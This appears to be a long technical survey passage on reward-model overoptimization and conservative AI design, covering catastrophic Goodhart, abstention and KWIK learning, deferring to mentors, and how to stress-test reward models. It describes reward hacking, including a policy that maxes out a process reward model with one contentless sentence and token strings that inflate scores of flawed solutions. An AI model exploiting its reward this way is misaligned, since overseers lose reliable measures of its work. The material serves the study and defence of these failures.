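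Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely bad outputs, and each label corrects the score of only the output it describes. If developers label 1.8 million samples from the starting system, Dandapanthula and colleagues' theorem implies that, with 95% probability, at least 21% of the optimized system's outputs will still be bad. Their sampling method needs about 20,000 labels to correct every score with the same probability. It starts from a policy optimized against the uncorrected reward model and samples that policy's less likely outputs more often than the policy itself would. A real reward model would generalize from each label, so the difference between the two methods would probably be smaller.

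In experiments on clinical notes and on flattering answers, correcting the reward model with these samples reduced reward hacking, but correcting it with samples from the starting system didn't. The theory assumes that the true reward is close to the uncorrected score, an assumption that Dandapanthula and colleagues say developers usually can't verify.

### What a KL penalty can't prevent

Coverage and KL divergence can give opposite impressions of how far a policy has moved. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study a proxy reward U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above t eventually shrinks more slowly than exp(−at) for every positive a. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting system, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and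 KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

The proof raises the probability of a proxy reward above t to c/t, for some constant c. Answers in this range each have a proxy reward above t, so together they add at least about c to the average proxy reward. Suppose the probability of a proxy reward above t is 1/t³ under the starting system, and let c = 10.

| Threshold t | Chance before | Chance after | Gain in average proxy reward | KL divergence | Coverage C |
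|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 15 | 0.15 nats | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 nats | 100 million |

With a larger threshold, the same gain requires almost no KL divergence. If the tail were exponential, a gain of about 10 would require about 10 nats at either threshold. The policies in the table answer as before at least 99% of the time, so the average true reward hardly changes if that reward is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

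The theorem shows that such policies exist, but ordinary training might not find them. Reinforcement learning trains on sampled answers, and it is very unlikely to sample one with a probability of 1 in a billion. Kwa and colleagues also say the outcome depends on how training proceeds. A bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but clipping the reward can introduce other errors. In their example, a stock-trading system would stop distinguishing large losses from enormous ones.

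Another remedy is to penalize a different divergence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use the Rényi divergence

D_α = 1/(α − 1) · log(average of (π/π₀)^α under π₀)

with α above 1. At α = 2 this is the logarithm of coverage, so it rises from 11.5 to 18.4 nats in the table while the KL divergence falls almost to zero. They prove that a limit on Rényi divergence also limits the average proxy reward when the chance of a reward above t shrinks at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to constants, for some positive θ. The power law in the table is heavier than that, but its variance is finite, so the Cauchy–Schwarz argument still gives a limit.

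The same paper shows that rewards under best-of-n grow at most roughly as (log n)^(1/θ). Going from 100 to 10,000 candidates multiplies this bound by 1.4 for normal tails (θ = 2) and by 4 for heavier tails with θ = ½. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on reward models, higher-order Rényi penalties kept proxy and gold reward closer together than a KL penalty did.

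The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested didn't appear to produce heavy-tailed scores. Scores from Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, were roughly normal on 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, though its scores on random tokens were harder to interpret. The researchers also searched for token sequences with very high scores. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have required 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The tests, from 2024, used small reward models, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts.

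Light tails alone don't prevent overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty can raise the true reward without limit if the true reward has no upper bound and the error is light-tailed and independent of it. They think Gao and colleagues' gold reward fell anyway because the errors weren't independent of quality.

In one example from Kwa and colleagues, errors average zero at every level of true reward. True reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Answers with a true reward between −1 and 1 have normally distributed errors with a variance of 4, and all other answers are scored correctly. Selecting for very high scores then returns mostly answers from that middle range, because large errors there are more common than exceptional answers elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the average true reward as 0, while calculating it from the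 normal density gives 1, the top of the middle range. Under either limit, the true reward stops improving while the score keeps rising.

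## Handling the cases the system will not approve

A system that accepts an answer only if a low estimate of its value beats a safe default needs a way to handle the answers that fail. It can reject them, ask a person, or take an action known to be safe. Rejecting a good answer loses all of its value. Asking takes time and money, and it helps only if the person can judge the answer. A safe action gives up whatever a better one would have gained, and sometimes no safe action exists. A driverless car can often pull over, but a surgical robot that stops halfway through an operation may do more harm than one that continues.

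The best choice depends on the chance p that the case is bad. Suppose the loss is 100 for accepting a bad case, 5 for rejecting a good one, and 1 for asking a person who is always right. The expected loss is then 100p for accepting and 5(1 − p) for rejecting. The system should accept when p is below 1%, reject when p is above 80%, and ask in between. But developers rarely have a reliable estimate of p for unfamiliar cases. They could instead assign an infinite loss to wrong answers, so that the system answers only when it is certain. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes KWIK learning, short for "knows what it knows", as roughly this extreme.

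### Answering only when every hypothesis agrees

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a learning task in which the correct rule belongs to a known set of hypotheses. The environment presents inputs one at a time in any order, even the worst possible order. For each input, the learner either answers or asks for the correct answer. One wrong answer makes the run a failure, and the number of questions must stay below a fixed limit.

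If the set of hypotheses is finite and the answers it receives are free of noise, the learner can apply the unanimity rule at each step:

1. Work out what each remaining hypothesis predicts for the new input.
2. If the predictions are all the same, give that answer.
3. If they differ, ask, and eliminate every hypothesis that predicted something else.

Li, Littman and Walsh illustrate this with a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. With four patrons, Ann, Bob, Cal and Dee, there are 12 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. When Ann and Bob come in, the hypotheses give different predictions, so the learner asks. If a fight breaks out, the instigator is Ann or Bob and the peacemaker is Cal or Dee, which leaves four pairs. When Cal and Dee come in, all four predict peace, so the learner can answer. When Ann and Cal come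 in, it has to ask again. A second fight would show that Ann is the instigator and Dee the peacemaker.

A learner with N hypotheses needs at most N − 1 questions. It asks only when the hypotheses disagree, so every reply eliminates at least one. The correct hypothesis is never eliminated, so after N − 1 questions it is the only one left. The unanimity rule also guarantees that the learner never gives a wrong answer.

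Tolerating a single mistake greatly reduces the number of questions a learner needs. Suppose the answers are yes or no, and the learner has q questions left. If at most q + 1 hypotheses predict the minority answer, it can give the majority answer, because after a mistake it would have enough questions to distinguish the remaining hypotheses. Otherwise it asks, and the reply eliminates at least q + 2 hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, 12 questions are enough, compared with 99 if no mistake is acceptable. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) gives an optimal algorithm for this trade-off between mistakes and questions and extends it to infinite sets of hypotheses.

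Requiring a learner to be certain before it rejects a case can also force it to ask a very large number of questions. Suppose a case is good if it meets every condition on an unknown list, and each condition concerns one of n yes-or-no features. A learner that rejects whenever it is unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes, all of them wrong rejections, because each one reveals at least one condition that isn't on the list. Li, Littman and Walsh point out that a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) questions for the same task, since it must be certain that a case is bad before rejecting it. For n = 40, that means at most 41 wrong rejections for the first learner and about a million questions for the second. The first learner's limit holds only if someone tells it which of the cases it rejected were good.

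### Why the limit is no help for large networks

A network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2^16,000,000,000 possible settings, so a limit of N − 1 questions is too large to be useful. Even if each question eliminated half the settings, it could take 16 billion questions to get down to one. Many settings compute the same function, but the number of different functions is still enormous. A large network can also usually fit either label for a new input without changing its answers on the old ones, so the remaining settings would disagree about almost every unfamiliar case, and the learner would keep asking.

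Developers could treat the five members of an ensemble as the hypotheses instead. Four questions would then be enough, but the guarantee would require one of the five to be right about every input.

Noisy answers increase the number of questions needed. Li, Littman and Walsh's bound requires 738 questions to estimate a single preference probability to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. For a linear function of d features, d exact answers are enough, because the score of any further input can be calculated from them. With noisy answers, the known bound grows roughly as d³/ε⁴, where ε is the allowed error. Doubling the number of features multiplies the bound by about eight, and halving the allowed error multiplies it by about 16.

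Taylor and colleagues noted in 2016 that efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple classes, such as small finite sets and linear functions of a few features. The guarantees also assume realizability. Taylor and colleagues mention a variant that relaxes this assumption, but the labels it needs may grow exponentially with the number of features, even for linear hypotheses.

One example is a classifier meant to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. In its training photographs, all the Soviet tanks are in sunshine and all the American ones are under clouds. If the learner's hypotheses include both "tank type" and "brightness", they give different answers for a sunny photograph of an American tank, so the learner asks for clarification. If "brightness" is the only one of its hypotheses that fits the training photographs, the learner confidently labels the tank Soviet.

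### Abstaining on inputs that an adversary chooses

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that tolerates a small share of errors and makes no queries after training. The classifier learns from n labeled examples of ordinary cases and then receives a batch of n unlabeled test inputs. An adversary who knows the classifier may choose those inputs freely. The correct rule must belong to a known class with finite VC dimension d and be the same in training and testing.

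The Rejectron algorithm first trains a classifier h. It then searches the same class for another classifier that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many test inputs. It rejects every input on which the two differ, and repeats the search until no such classifier disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the test inputs. If h were wrong about more than that share of the inputs the algorithm still accepts, the correct rule would be such a classifier, so the algorithm couldn't have stopped.

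With probability at least 1 − δ, the errors are at most a share ε of the test inputs, and the algorithm rejects at most a share ε of ordinary cases, where

ε = √((2d/n) · log₂ 2n) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

For d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 5%, this gives 5.9%. The VC dimension of a large neural network is so high that the bound would be uninformative.

No such limit can hold for rejections of the test inputs themselves. If 40% of them are unlike anything in training, the algorithm may have to reject all of those. The theorem also fails if no rule in the class is exactly right. Goldwasser and colleagues show that when the best rule is wrong 1% of the time, no method can guarantee keeping both errors and wrong rejections below 3.5%.

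As with conformal intervals, an average error rate gives weak protection against a search. A rate of 5.9% allows 5,900 errors in 100,000 inputs, and the search might return one of them.

The algorithm needs to see the whole batch because an adversary who finds one error can repeat it. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this on handwritten letters. For each of eight letters, they took one example that a classifier misread and made 3,000 copies, each with a tiny change to a single pixel. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, a network that learns when to abstain but doesn't look at the test batch, had an error rate of 77%, presumably on the copies alone, since half of the test set was ordinary letters. A simplified form of their approach, which learns to tell test inputs from training inputs, kept both errors and wrong rejections low at a suitable threshold.

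### Deferring to a mentor

Rejection is harder for an agent that acts in the world, because doing nothing is also an action. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), the agent can hand a decision to a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe.

The agent keeps a posterior over models of the world and selects the most probable ones until they cover a share β of its belief. It follows the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst of these models. It defers to the mentor if even the best policy has a worst-case value of zero. It also defers if the mentor would earn sufficiently more under models of the world and the mentor drawn at random from its beliefs.

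The proofs assume that the true world and the mentor's policy are both among the possibilities the agent considers, and that actual rewards never fall below some positive minimum. To prevent an event E, the agent must also consider a "twin" of the true world that is identical until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterward. If w is the twin's prior probability, then

P(the agent is never the first to cause E) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/w

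The twin and the true world make the same predictions until E happens, so no earlier observation can distinguish them. If β is high enough, the twin stays among the models the agent considers, and any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another action or defers. This works even for events the designers never thought of, but β may have to be very close to 1. If w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.99999999.

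Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position, and that the chance of it deferring to the mentor falls to zero. They put no limit on how long this takes, and in general the agent's choices can't be computed. The safety theorem doesn't cover events that the mentor causes or that have already happened. The agent also doesn't become a copy of the mentor. If the mentor flips a fair coin between two actions and one gives twice the reward, the agent chooses that one more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

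Comparing the agent with a mentor in the same position also leaves a gap. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that an agent can ruin its prospects and then pass such a test, because the mentor could do no better from there.

### Asking before the mistake

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study irreversible mistakes. An agent that is 99.99% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps, so the total risk over all steps has to approach zero, not just the average risk per step. They prove that, in general, an agent either keeps asking its mentor for help at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfect.

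An agent that can ask a mentor for help can bring both its added risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor, and its rate of questions toward zero under two assumptions. The first is that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. The second is that advice carries over between similar situations. Using the mentor's action for situation x′ in situation x must change the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between x and x′, for some constant L. This distance has to reflect the differences that matter. If a poisoned burrito and a safe one have nearly the same features, the second assumption fails.

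Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extended this to agents that must also earn a high reward. The agent starts with no knowledge of its environment, never gets a reset, and may never see the same situation twice. Their bound on the total shortfall from the mentor grows with the number of steps T as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. The average shortfall per step therefore shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)). To halve this bound takes 64 times as many steps with two dimensions and about 4 million times as many with ten.

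Experiments show that it is hard to recognize when to ask for help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested agents in CoinRun, a video game in which agents often learn a goal that matches the intended one only in training. Asking for help consistently improved performance, but methods that used the agent's internal state to decide when to ask did so only after the agent had made mistakes. The internal state didn't seem to represent the coin, so these methods couldn't use it to detect that the coin had moved. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this problem, in which agents train without access to an expert and must then decide when to call on one in changed environments.

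### Flagging unusual steps in a plan

On Arbital, Yudkowsky proposes that the system ask the user about individual steps of a plan. To make a burrito, a conservative planner would buy ingredients and cook them, since that is how people usually make burritos. If building one with a nanomachine had fewer side effects, the system could propose that plan but flag the unusual step and wait for the user to check it. Or it could look for a plan with few unusual steps, so that it would need to ask the user fewer questions.

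Flags could also catch errors in other safety measures. In Yudkowsky's example, a loophole in a measure of side effects leads to a plan to turn all reachable matter into pink cars. The plan includes taking apart stars, which is unlike anything in previously approved plans, so the system wouldn't do it automatically.

The detector would need to be very accurate to check long plans. If it wrongly flags 1% of ordinary steps, 87% of 200-step plans will contain at least one false flag. Checking steps separately can also miss a dangerous combination of ordinary steps. In case a search finds a loophole in the definition of "conservative", Yudkowsky suggested that the system also treat a case as an exception if it is the only passing case with the special property the search was looking for. He warned that this rule might be hard to define, because any planned event is special in that it was planned.

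### What people can check, and what caution loses

Developers can reduce the number of questions by rejecting some cases without asking or by tolerating a few mistakes. A reviewer who can't judge the cases is harder to make up for. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system that writes novels. It could copy an existing book and reword it enough to defeat a text search, and even a reviewer more intelligent than the system might miss the copying. They discuss Christiano's proposal that the system submit a report with each action, such as a list of the books it drew on. But nobody knows what form of report would reveal an offense that the developers hadn't thought of.

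Arbital's *Reliable prediction* notes that a learner that chooses its own questions may ask people "weird" questions instead of informative ones. A KWIK learner asks only about cases that arise, but those cases can also be weird if they come from a search for the highest score.

Wrong replies also undermine the guarantees. In the basic KWIK algorithm, one wrong reply eliminates the correct hypothesis for good. If a reviewer has a 5% chance of approving each bad case, independent of the others, and a search submits 100 of them, the chance that at least one gets through is 99.4%. The reviewer's approval then becomes another proxy for the search to exploit. Cohen and Hutter also warn that a mentor who watches an agent and steps in when needed might not recognize a dangerous sequence of actions, even one too complex for the mentor ever to carry out. They therefore rely on the agent's pessimism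 for safety and use the mentor mainly to maintain performance.

A cautious system also rejects good cases. On ordinary lowercase letters, SelectiveNet made errors on only 0.02% of the cases it accepted, but it rejected 21% of the letters. Goldwasser and colleagues had set it to answer about 70% of inputs, so the rejection rate partly reflects their choice. On an even mix of lowercase and capital letters, it rejected 46%. If it rejected lowercase letters at the same rate as before, it rejected about 71% of the capitals, even though each had a correct label among the eight it was trained on.

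Cohen and Hutter's theorem shows the same drawback in an agent, because it applies to good events as well as bad ones. An agent pessimistic enough to never cause a new kind of disaster may also never be the first to use a new kind of cure. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 experiment by Gaskett in which planning for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good. Their own agent can still learn something new from a mentor, but only if the mentor thinks of it and tries it first.

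## Testing how much optimization the score withstands

Suppose a developer has finished a reward model, perhaps with a penalty for uncertainty, and someone must decide how hard a system may optimize against it. The test has five steps:

1. Choose a measure of true quality that doesn't share the reward model's errors.
2. Optimize against the score with a small budget, then with larger ones.
3. Plot the score and the true quality at every budget.
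4. Read the answers with the highest scores.
5. Repeat the test with a search that also tries to get past the uncertainty estimate.

The result is a statement such as "true quality kept rising up to best-of-512 on math problems". It holds for that optimizer, budget and kind of task.

### What accuracy on existing answers leaves out

Counting how often a reward model prefers the better answer in a fixed set of pairs takes much less compute than optimizing a policy against it. However, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between this accuracy and the performance of the resulting policies. Reward models with similar accuracy could lead to different policies, and accuracy alone could miss overoptimization. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points to the reason, which is that the reward model has to be reliable in the parts of the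 output space that optimization will reach, and the existing labels may come from elsewhere. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore lists a high correlation with the trained policy's performance as a requirement for a good benchmark.

Pooling many prompts can also make a score look more useful than it is. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2026 audit by Eddie Landesberg of best-of-4 selection on 5,000 prompts, in which a judge's overall correlation with the labels made it look much better at choosing among answers to the same prompt than it was. A judge that only recognized easy prompts would show a good correlation, because easy prompts tend to get good answers, but it would choose among the four answers at random.

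Robustness benchmarks go further by altering the answers. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) built one for process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole. They had GPT-4o alter existing math problems and solutions in eight ways. Four, such as rephrasing, kept the reasoning intact, while the other four damaged it or separated it from its question.

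The test covered two models with 7 billion parameters each, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM. Harmless changes moved the average score by no more than 0.04. Changing the numbers in the question lowered it by 0.85 for Qwen and 0.45 for Skywork, and inserting a false assumption lowered it by 0.78 for Qwen but only 0.15 for Skywork. For solutions paired with the wrong question, the paper's text and its table of averages conflict on which model does better. Qwen failed completely when Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy on its scores, even though it looks like the safer model to optimize against on most of these figures.

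### Choosing the measure of quality

Problems with known answers give the clearest measure. A developer can check thousands of answers with almost no effort, and long or well-formatted text earns no extra credit. But a correct answer counts as good even if the reasoning behind it is wrong. The problems must also suit the policy's ability. One of the models in Afrin and Shihab's study failed every problem in HumanEval, a set of programming tasks with automatic tests. Because all its candidates were equally bad, choosing among them couldn't show whether a judge was any good.

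Most open-ended tasks have no answer key, so many experiments use a gold model, which can score any number of answers. It shows whether optimization exploits the differences between the proxy and the gold model, but not how far the gold model's scores are from what people want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their experiments, and note that even human labelers may choose an answer that only appears to match their intent. They also warn that their results may not carry over to real systems, for instance because reward models are substantially correlated with one another. A long search can also take the policy outside the training data of both the proxy and the gold model.

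Human judges come closest to measuring the quality that matters, but a full curve needs many judgments. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true win rate of 55% from an even split, a developer needs about 780 comparisons, so testing ten optimization budgets would take 7,800. A reasonable compromise is to draw the curve with a gold model or an answer key and use human judges only at the starting system, the apparent peak and the largest budget. The judges also need a way to check what they read, such as the sources behind a summary or a log that shows whether the tests ran.

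### Why an evaluator trained on the same data flatters the result

Preference data contain systematic mistakes, and every model trained on them can learn the same ones. In the earlier example, the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers had an average score of about 4.6, half of it quality and half error. If half of the error's variance comes from mistakes in the data and half from the model itself, each source adds about 1.15 to that score. An evaluator trained on the same data shares the errors from the data, so it rates the chosen answer at about 3.4 on average and overstates its quality by half. An evaluator with unrelated errors would rate it at about 2.3 on average, which matches its true quality.

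The curve can also have the wrong shape, because the evaluator's score can keep rising while the answers get worse. This would explain why Eisenstein and colleagues saw more overoptimization with PaLM 2.

Splitting the data is only a partial remedy. Eisenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bai and colleagues (2022) trained one reward model on each half of their data, then used one to train the policy and the other to evaluate it. The two models' scores diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point. But both reward models started from language models with the same pretraining data, so the gap between their scores may understate the problem.

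A model from a different family, trained on different data, is a better evaluator, though it has its own biases. Because a model judge may favor whichever answer comes first, Eisenstein and colleagues had PaLM 2 compare each pair of answers eight times in each order and took the majority verdict.

### Raising the budget

Best-of-n is the easiest place to start, because one batch of answers gives the whole curve. Suppose a developer draws N answers to a prompt and ranks them by proxy score. In a random group of n of them, the answer in place j from the bottom wins with probability

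C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With four answers and groups of two, the answers win 0, 1, 2 and 3 of the six possible pairs, from the lowest score to the highest. Averaging the true quality of the answers with these weights estimates the result of best-of-n for every n up to N. Near n = N the estimate depends on only one or two answers per prompt, so it takes many prompts to make it precise.

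Testing with large budgets takes a lot of compute. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 hours on an A100, a data-center graphics processor, to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which reached 8.4 nats. Reaching 12 nats would take about 440,000 answers per prompt and, at the same rate, 25,000 hours.

If the developer plans to train a policy on the score, the test has to include such training. Training can move the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n does, and the policy can learn to exploit the score in a way that none of the original samples did. At least one run should have little or no KL penalty, since the penalty may otherwise stop the policy before it reaches outputs that the reward model scores incorrectly.

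The number of training steps is a poor measure of how much a policy has been optimized. Coste and colleagues trained for 3,000 steps in most experiments but doubled that number for their largest reward models, because the policy improved more slowly against them. With equal numbers of steps, the larger models might have looked more robust only because the policy had been optimized less. It is better to compare runs at several values of the proxy reward and the KL divergence.

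Optimization in the test should go well past the level of the intended use, if possible until true quality has clearly fallen. If quality never falls, the test gives only a lower bound on how much optimization the score withstands.

### Reading the curves and the answers

The gap between the proxy-score and true-quality curves shows how much the score overstates quality. Ordinary noise widens this gap even while the answers improve, so a growing gap isn't always a problem. The warning sign is a true-quality curve that flattens or falls while the proxy score keeps rising.

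A safeguard can also narrow the gap without improving the answers much. In Afrin and Shihab's test, an ensemble of five judges raised the share of correct answers by 2.8 percentage points and reduced the gap, measured as the overstatement of the winner's score, by 0.107. A developer who looked only at the gap would have overrated the ensemble.

Small changes in the curve may be due to chance. With 1,000 problems and an accuracy near 80%, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points. Using the same problems at every budget makes comparisons between budgets more precise.

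Someone should also read the highest-scoring answers at the largest budget and compare them with the starting system's. Simple counts, like those that exposed the shared errors in Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles, can help. If the top answers have an unusual feature, its effect can be tested by adding it to ordinary answers, or removing it, and measuring how the score changes.

Tiwari and colleagues tested how much of a policy's reward gain depended on style. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, using rewards from a Skywork process reward model of the same size. On problems from the 2025 competition, training raised the average reward from 0.25 to 0.64. When they rephrased the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics, the average fell to 0.47, so 43% of the gain depended on wording.

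The rest of the gain remained after the rephrasing, but it probably didn't come from better mathematics. Accuracy on the training problems never rose above 3 to 4%, or about one of the competition's 30 problems.

### Searching against the safeguard

Researchers defending image classifiers against adversarial examples learned that a fixed attack is a poor test. Many defenses stopped the attacks their designers tried but failed against attacks designed specifically to break them. Some had only made the network's gradients less useful, so attacks that followed the gradient failed, but other searches could still find the errors. Hein and colleagues' network trained on plain noise is a small example.

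The results for process reward models show the same weakness in a newer setting. Before training a policy, Tiwari and colleagues used gradients to search for 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions when added to them. They optimized the tokens on eight solutions and tested them on eight others.

| Process reward model | Average score without added tokens | With 100 added tokens |
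|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The Qwen model seemed to resist the attack entirely. Tiwari and colleagues then trained a policy on its scores with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and favors those that score above their average. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy dropped to zero. The policy answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This answer got the maximum score because the Qwen model checks each step for errors and scores a solution by its worst step, and the answer makes no claims that could be wrong.

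The starting policy could solve few, if any, of these problems, so the experiment is better evidence that the score rewarded empty answers than that training destroyed an ability.

The scores already suggested that the gradient search was weak. On the eight solutions used for the optimization, the Qwen model's average score fell from 0.658 without added tokens to 0.437 with the best 100 tokens the search found. For the larger Skywork model, 100 tokens gave a slightly lower score than 50. When allowing more tokens lowers the score, the search has probably failed to find the maximum, and that failure is weak evidence about the reward model.

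The weakest test of a reward model with an uncertainty penalty is to optimize the original score and then check whether the penalty flags the highest-scoring answers. This resembles a test on fixed examples, because the optimization did not favor answers that avoid the penalty. Best-of-n or policy training on the penalized score is more realistic, because the finished system will use the score that way. If the penalty is based on disagreement within an ensemble, the test has to include a search for answers that every member overrates.

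The most demanding version of this test rewards the search for finding bad answers. A developer can adapt Bukharin and colleagues' attacker by replacing the target reward model's score with the penalized score, so that it searches for overrated answers that also appear familiar or certain. Starting from known failures and editing them until the penalty disappears helps. A separate measure must confirm that the answers are bad, because the attacker will also find good answers that its second reward model scores too low.

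The test also needs repeating after later training. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) argues that conservative training on fixed data can amplify reward hacking when a reasoning model later trains on its own new answers.

### Whether a statistical bound could replace the search

No search can prove that a worse answer doesn't exist, so Afrin and Shihab tried to bound the damage from a sample of ordinary answers. Let v be the variance of the score's error among answers to the same prompt, and let c be the largest error possible. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the winner among K candidates is at most

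√(2v · log(K/δ)) + (c/3) · log(K/δ)

apart from any error that is the same for every answer to the prompt.

Afrin and Shihab estimate v using their two outside measures of quality and two answers to each prompt. For each answer, they subtract the first measure from the score. Δ₁ is the difference between the two results, and Δ₂ is the same quantity computed with the second measure. The average of Δ₁Δ₂/2 estimates v. Taking differences removes any constant for the prompt, and the two measures' own errors average out of the product if they are unrelated to each other and to the score's error.

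With 80 pairs of answers, the estimated variance was typically 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was 0.61. Because that allowance shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, reducing it to 0.017 would take about 100,000 pairs. Even then, at 95% confidence with two or more candidates, the bound's second term alone would exceed c, the largest possible error. Afrin and Shihab report that the bound was valid but uninformative in every case they tried. The bound also assumes that the candidates come from the same distribution as the sample, but policy training changes the candidates' distribution.

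### What each family of methods has withstood

The table compares the main experiments on language models. Sizes are in parameters.

| Method | Optimizer and largest budget | Model size | True-reward measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Bukharin and colleagues) | Policy training, plus two rounds of a trained attacker | Reward model 8 billion | Gold model, 70 billion | Gold reward fell much less after its peak |
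| Penalty on best-of-n winners (Xu and colleagues) | PPO without KL penalty, 114 nats | Both models 1 billion | Model judge, 32 billion | No collapse |
| Ensemble from one pretrained network (Coste and colleagues) | Best-of-12,500, 8.4 nats; PPO, up to 6,000 steps | Policy 1.4 billion | Gold model, 7 billion | Pessimistic scores prevented overoptimization, with a small KL penalty in PPO |
| Ensemble with separate pretraining (Eisenstein and colleagues) | Best-of-64; policy training until improvement roughly stopped | Reward models up to 3 billion | Larger reward model and PaLM 2 | Less overoptimization, but shared errors remained |
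| Laplace posterior (Yang and colleagues) | Best-of-12,500, 8.4 nats | Policy 1.4 billion | Gold model, 7 billion | Higher gold score than with an ordinary reward model |
| Last-layer uncertainty (Zhang, Ton and colleagues) | PPO, final KL divergence not given | Both models 7 billion | GPT-4 and people | More wins than losses against ordinary PPO |
| Feature-prediction error (Yu and colleagues) | Best-of-512, 5.2 nats | Policy 3 billion | Known answers | Small decline on familiar problems, larger on a different kind |
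| Supported tokens (Dai and colleagues) | PPO, 158 steps in the GPT-4o test | Policy 7 billion | Gold model, 8 billion, and GPT-4o | Gold reward rose throughout |
| Chi-squared penalty (Huang and colleagues) | Selection from 8,192 answers | Reward models up to 7 billion | Known answers | Mostly within the margin of error of best-of-n |

The rows can't be read as a ranking, because the tasks and measures differ and a nat of best-of-n isn't equivalent to a nat of policy training. The methods also faced different kinds of search. Only Bukharin and colleagues trained an attacker to look for bad answers and repeated the attack on the repaired model. In the other experiments, the optimizer searched for high scores under the new rule, with no reward for finding where the rule failed.

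### Uncertainty weights in group-based training

Handling uncertain scores well is especially important in GRPO, because one overrated answer changes the training signal for the whole group. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with four answers to a request for a brief tip. A wordy answer full of buzzwords scores 20, and a short, useful one scores 8. GRPO subtracts the group average, 9, from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the wordy answer +1.66 and the useful one −0.15. Training then makes the useful answer less likely.

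Their remedy multiplies each answer's signal by a weight

s² / (s² + u²)

where u² is the variance implied by the width of the answer's conformal interval, and s² is the variance of the group's scores minus the average u². The result also has s in place of the ordinary standard deviation. Suppose u² is 100 for the wordy answer and 1 for the other three. The wordy answer's signal then falls from 1.66 to 0.40, but the useful answer's changes from −0.15 to −0.22. The weights apply only after GRPO has compared each score with the group average, and the overrated answer still counts fully toward that average. A weighted average would correct this. With weights of 1/u², the wordy answer would hardly count, the group average would be about 5.4, and the useful answer's signal would be positive.

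Pan and colleagues left a fair test of these weights to future work. Such a test would compare them with ordinary GRPO on problems with known answers and continue training until the ordinary policy's accuracy had clearly fallen. It should also check whether the policy trained with the weights learns to write bad answers that receive narrow intervals, since the weights would give those answers nearly full influence.

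## Whether the method solves the problem or moves it

The experiments so far show how particular safeguards held up against particular searches. A more general objection is that any such safeguard leaves developers needing what they lacked at the start:

1. A strong search returns the highest-scoring case that the rules allow.
2. A conservative rule allows only cases that pass as familiar.
3. If a bad case passes as familiar and outscores every good case that passes, the search returns the bad one.
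4. The rule is therefore safe only if "familiar" has no such loophole.
5. Developers turned to the rule because they couldn't define "good" without loopholes.
6. So the method replaces one demand for a definition without loopholes with another.

On Arbital, Yudkowsky raises this objection to his own proposal. He hoped conservatism would keep a search away from the extreme edge of a category and from regions the developers never imagined. But if developers rely on conservatism for this, it must itself withstand the search. He allows that the central notion of "conservative" might be simple enough to have no loopholes.

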